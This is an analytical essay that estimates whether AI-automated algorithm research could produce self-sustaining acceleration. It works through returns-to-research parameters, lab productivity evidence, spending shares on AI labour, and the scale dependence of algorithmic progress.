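If β is 0.5, Eth and Davidson's range for r gives a p between 0.75 and 1.5. If β is 0.1, it gives a p between 0.95 and 1.1, and growth would stay close to exponential for many doublings at either end of that range.

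Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a year. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9 but software initially doubles every three days because so many AI researchers start work at once. Capacity then doubles about 30 times in the first year, whereas it was doubling about six times a year from all sources when they wrote. Progress in the second year equals only about one and a half years at that earlier rate.

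### A threshold for each point of capability

Cunningham and colleagues use figures from today's AI laboratories and don't assume that AI does all the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Growth accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

- **Returns to research.** They take algorithmic efficiency to have grown about threefold a year, and research effort to have grown at the same rate, so r is 1. Effort here includes staff and computing power, weighted by what laboratories spend on each.
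- **The response of capability to efficiency.** Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute increases by a factor of e, or 2.72. If better algorithms are worth as much as more compute, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. They define capability as e raised to the power of the index, which makes the elasticity 6.5.
- **The response of research effort to capability.** They found almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

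The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. To gain one point through better algorithms alone, a laboratory has to raise efficiency by roughly 15%. When r is 1, it then needs about 15% more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. If using a model that scores one point higher increases research effort by more than that, growth speeds up. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

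Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not conclusively found that AI made engineers more productive, but in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. With these figures, the product of the three quantities is 0.56, which gives a p of 0.78 if β is 0.5.

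The engineers would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Also, the survey comes from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points don't describe exactly the same improvement.

### Changing one input

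The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. But research effort includes work on every phase. Estimates for the whole process range from 3.5-fold a year (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) to tenfold (Ho, 2026).

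Cunningham and colleagues list the tenfold figure but don't calculate what it would imply. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort still grows threefold, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. With the 3.5-fold figure, the threshold would be about 13%, so the same gain would be too small.

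The table varies three of the inputs and gives p for β = 0.5.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effort | Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Threshold | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold | 9% | 15% | 0.78 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold | 9% | 7% | 1.09 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold | 9% | 11% | 0.90 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold | 4% | 7% | 0.80 |
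| 3-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold | 4% | 15% | 0.64 |

Only the second row leads to acceleration, and small changes to its figures would remove it. If effort had grown 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold, or if engineers had become 3.2 times as productive instead of four times, the loop would be at the threshold. The number of AI chips in the world has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so 3.7-fold growth in effort is well within the uncertainty.

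Productivity per engineer also overstates the gain in total research effort, because laboratories spend much of their money on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share stayed constant, making engineers four times as productive would raise total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. That is below both thresholds, and only a fifth of the 15% one.

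The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026), where he judged the loop several times too weak. The central figures of Cunningham and colleagues put the shortfall at only a factor of 1.8. Their result would be closer to his if engineers became twice as productive instead of four times, or if researchers' pay were only a third of costs.

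But the average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If engineers were 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16, the gain would have been about 2% a point in the first half and 15% in the second, which is almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

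### What spending on AI researchers implies

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the missing quantity, the response of research effort to capability, without relying on engineers' reports of their own productivity. A laboratory can get more AI labour by using a better model or by running more copies of the model it has. If it spends efficiently, the response equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, where γ measures how much a better model is worth in extra copies. Existing estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, so a model one point better is worth about 15% to 35% more copies.

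With a γ of 0.3, the loop would reach the original threshold only if laboratories spent about half of their research budgets on running AI. With a γ of 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the required share falls to about a quarter for a γ of 0.3 and about half for a γ of 0.15. No laboratory has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

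The share may be rising quickly. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds such work much more valuable than before, but it doesn't show how large the share has become. A rise from 0.01% to 1%, for example, would be 100-fold but still leave the loop very weak.

The estimate of γ is also fragile. It comes from dividing one study's result by another's, and the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models. A one-point gain in capability might help little with routine coding but a great deal with choosing which experiment to run.

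METR has measured the value of running AI for longer on one research task, which was to make a small language model train faster. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements for less money, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues infer that this part of the feedback loop is currently weak. The curve for the agents comes from a single run on a task that many people had already worked on, so it is limited evidence of how agents would do in a less explored area.

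### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Laboratories have reported several signs that AI is speeding up their work. Anthropic said its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a research project. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

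None of these figures measures the pace of algorithmic progress. Engineers who merge eight times as much code may be merging longer or less important code. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. People can even report a gain when there was a loss. In a 2025 study by METR researchers, experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped them up, but the tools slowed them down on average.

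A real change in the pace of progress should show up in efficiency. If efficiency used to grow threefold a year, doubling the pace would make it grow ninefold a year. If AI had quadrupled all research effort, over and above its usual growth, then with λ = 0.6 progress would be 2.3 times as fast and efficiency would grow about 12-fold a year. If only the work of staff became four times as productive, and staff account for a third of the effort, efficiency would grow a little over fourfold a year.

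Ho's tenfold estimate includes more kinds of improvement than the threefold one, so it isn't good evidence for such a doubling. To detect a change of pace, someone would have to measure the same kind of efficiency in the same way before and after AI began to help. Outsiders can't do this well because laboratories rarely publish how much computing power they used to train models after 2024. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to release those figures and a breakdown of research spending. They also want a randomised trial of how much productivity rises as AI becomes more capable. Such a trial would measure the missing response directly, whereas most existing studies compare working with AI to working without it.

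In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. These forecasts predate much of the evidence from laboratories. They also include growth in hardware, so they aren't estimates of r.

### Progress that depends on scale

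All these calculations treat a better algorithm as equivalent to more computing power. If an algorithm is twice as efficient, a model trained on a thousand chips should be as good as one that previously needed two thousand, and the gain should be the same for a model trained on ten chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenge this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), where they found that pretraining efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Much of what looks like better algorithms may therefore depend on having more computing power.

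Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual assumption is that capability C is A × T. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. If T then doubles to 200, capability jumps to 40,000, because the laboratory can now use algorithms that it had already found.

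A researcher who watched this laboratory while A and T grew together, with A always slightly below T, would see algorithms and computing power contributing equally. Nothing in the data would show that progress was about to stop when the supply of chips did, so this history does not test the closed loop.

Scale dependence could also raise the threshold. If progress on fixed hardware were only 1.5-fold a year, as at small scales, and research effort still grew threefold, r would be 0.37. A model one point better would then have to raise research effort by about 50%, instead of 15%. If progress were 2.5-fold, the required increase would be about 20%. These figures still use the elasticity of 6.5, which assumes that algorithms and computing power are interchangeable.

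Eth and Davidson suggest that past growth in hardware might have helped researchers find better algorithms. Each time computers became larger, researchers could look for algorithms suited to a size nobody had tried, and they found the easy ones first. With fixed hardware, they would have no new sizes to explore, so returns could diminish faster than they did historically.

But laboratories may have found algorithms for large scales because they were looking for them. A company that expects to have three times as many chips next year has little reason to perfect methods for the number it has now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI asked to improve itself on fixed hardware might instead look for algorithms suited to that hardware, as university groups with few chips already do. Gundlach's result would then reflect the choices of a growing industry, and the closed loop could be stronger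 than the historical data imply. Deciding between these explanations would take a sustained effort to improve algorithms at a fixed scale.

### How far a measurement reaches

Better data would narrow the range for r today, but r can change. Eth and Davidson point out that r must eventually fall to zero, since there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. They think r is more likely to be above 1 when AI takes over the research if that happens soon, or if the limit is still far off.

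How fast r falls can matter more than its current value. Suppose we knew that r was exactly 1.4, with β at 0.5 and AI doing all the research. If r then fell by 0.1 with each doubling of efficiency, it would pass 1 after four doublings, and the growth rate would never be more than 32% above its starting level. If r fell by 0.01 with each doubling, it would stay above 1 for 40 doublings, and the growth rate would rise 16-fold. After one doubling, r would be 1.3 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. Both differ from 1.4 by much less than the uncertainty in the estimate for computer vision, so a laboratory would struggle to tell the cases apart at the start.

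The existing measurements cover short ranges. The vision data span about 13 doublings of efficiency, and the 16 points between the two Claude models correspond to fewer than four doublings, if better algorithms produced all of the gain. Ord argues that no finite range can settle whether growth will blow up. Predicting a thousandfold rise in efficiency takes much less evidence, because developers would need to know r and β over only ten doublings, with AI doing the research on a fixed stock of chips.
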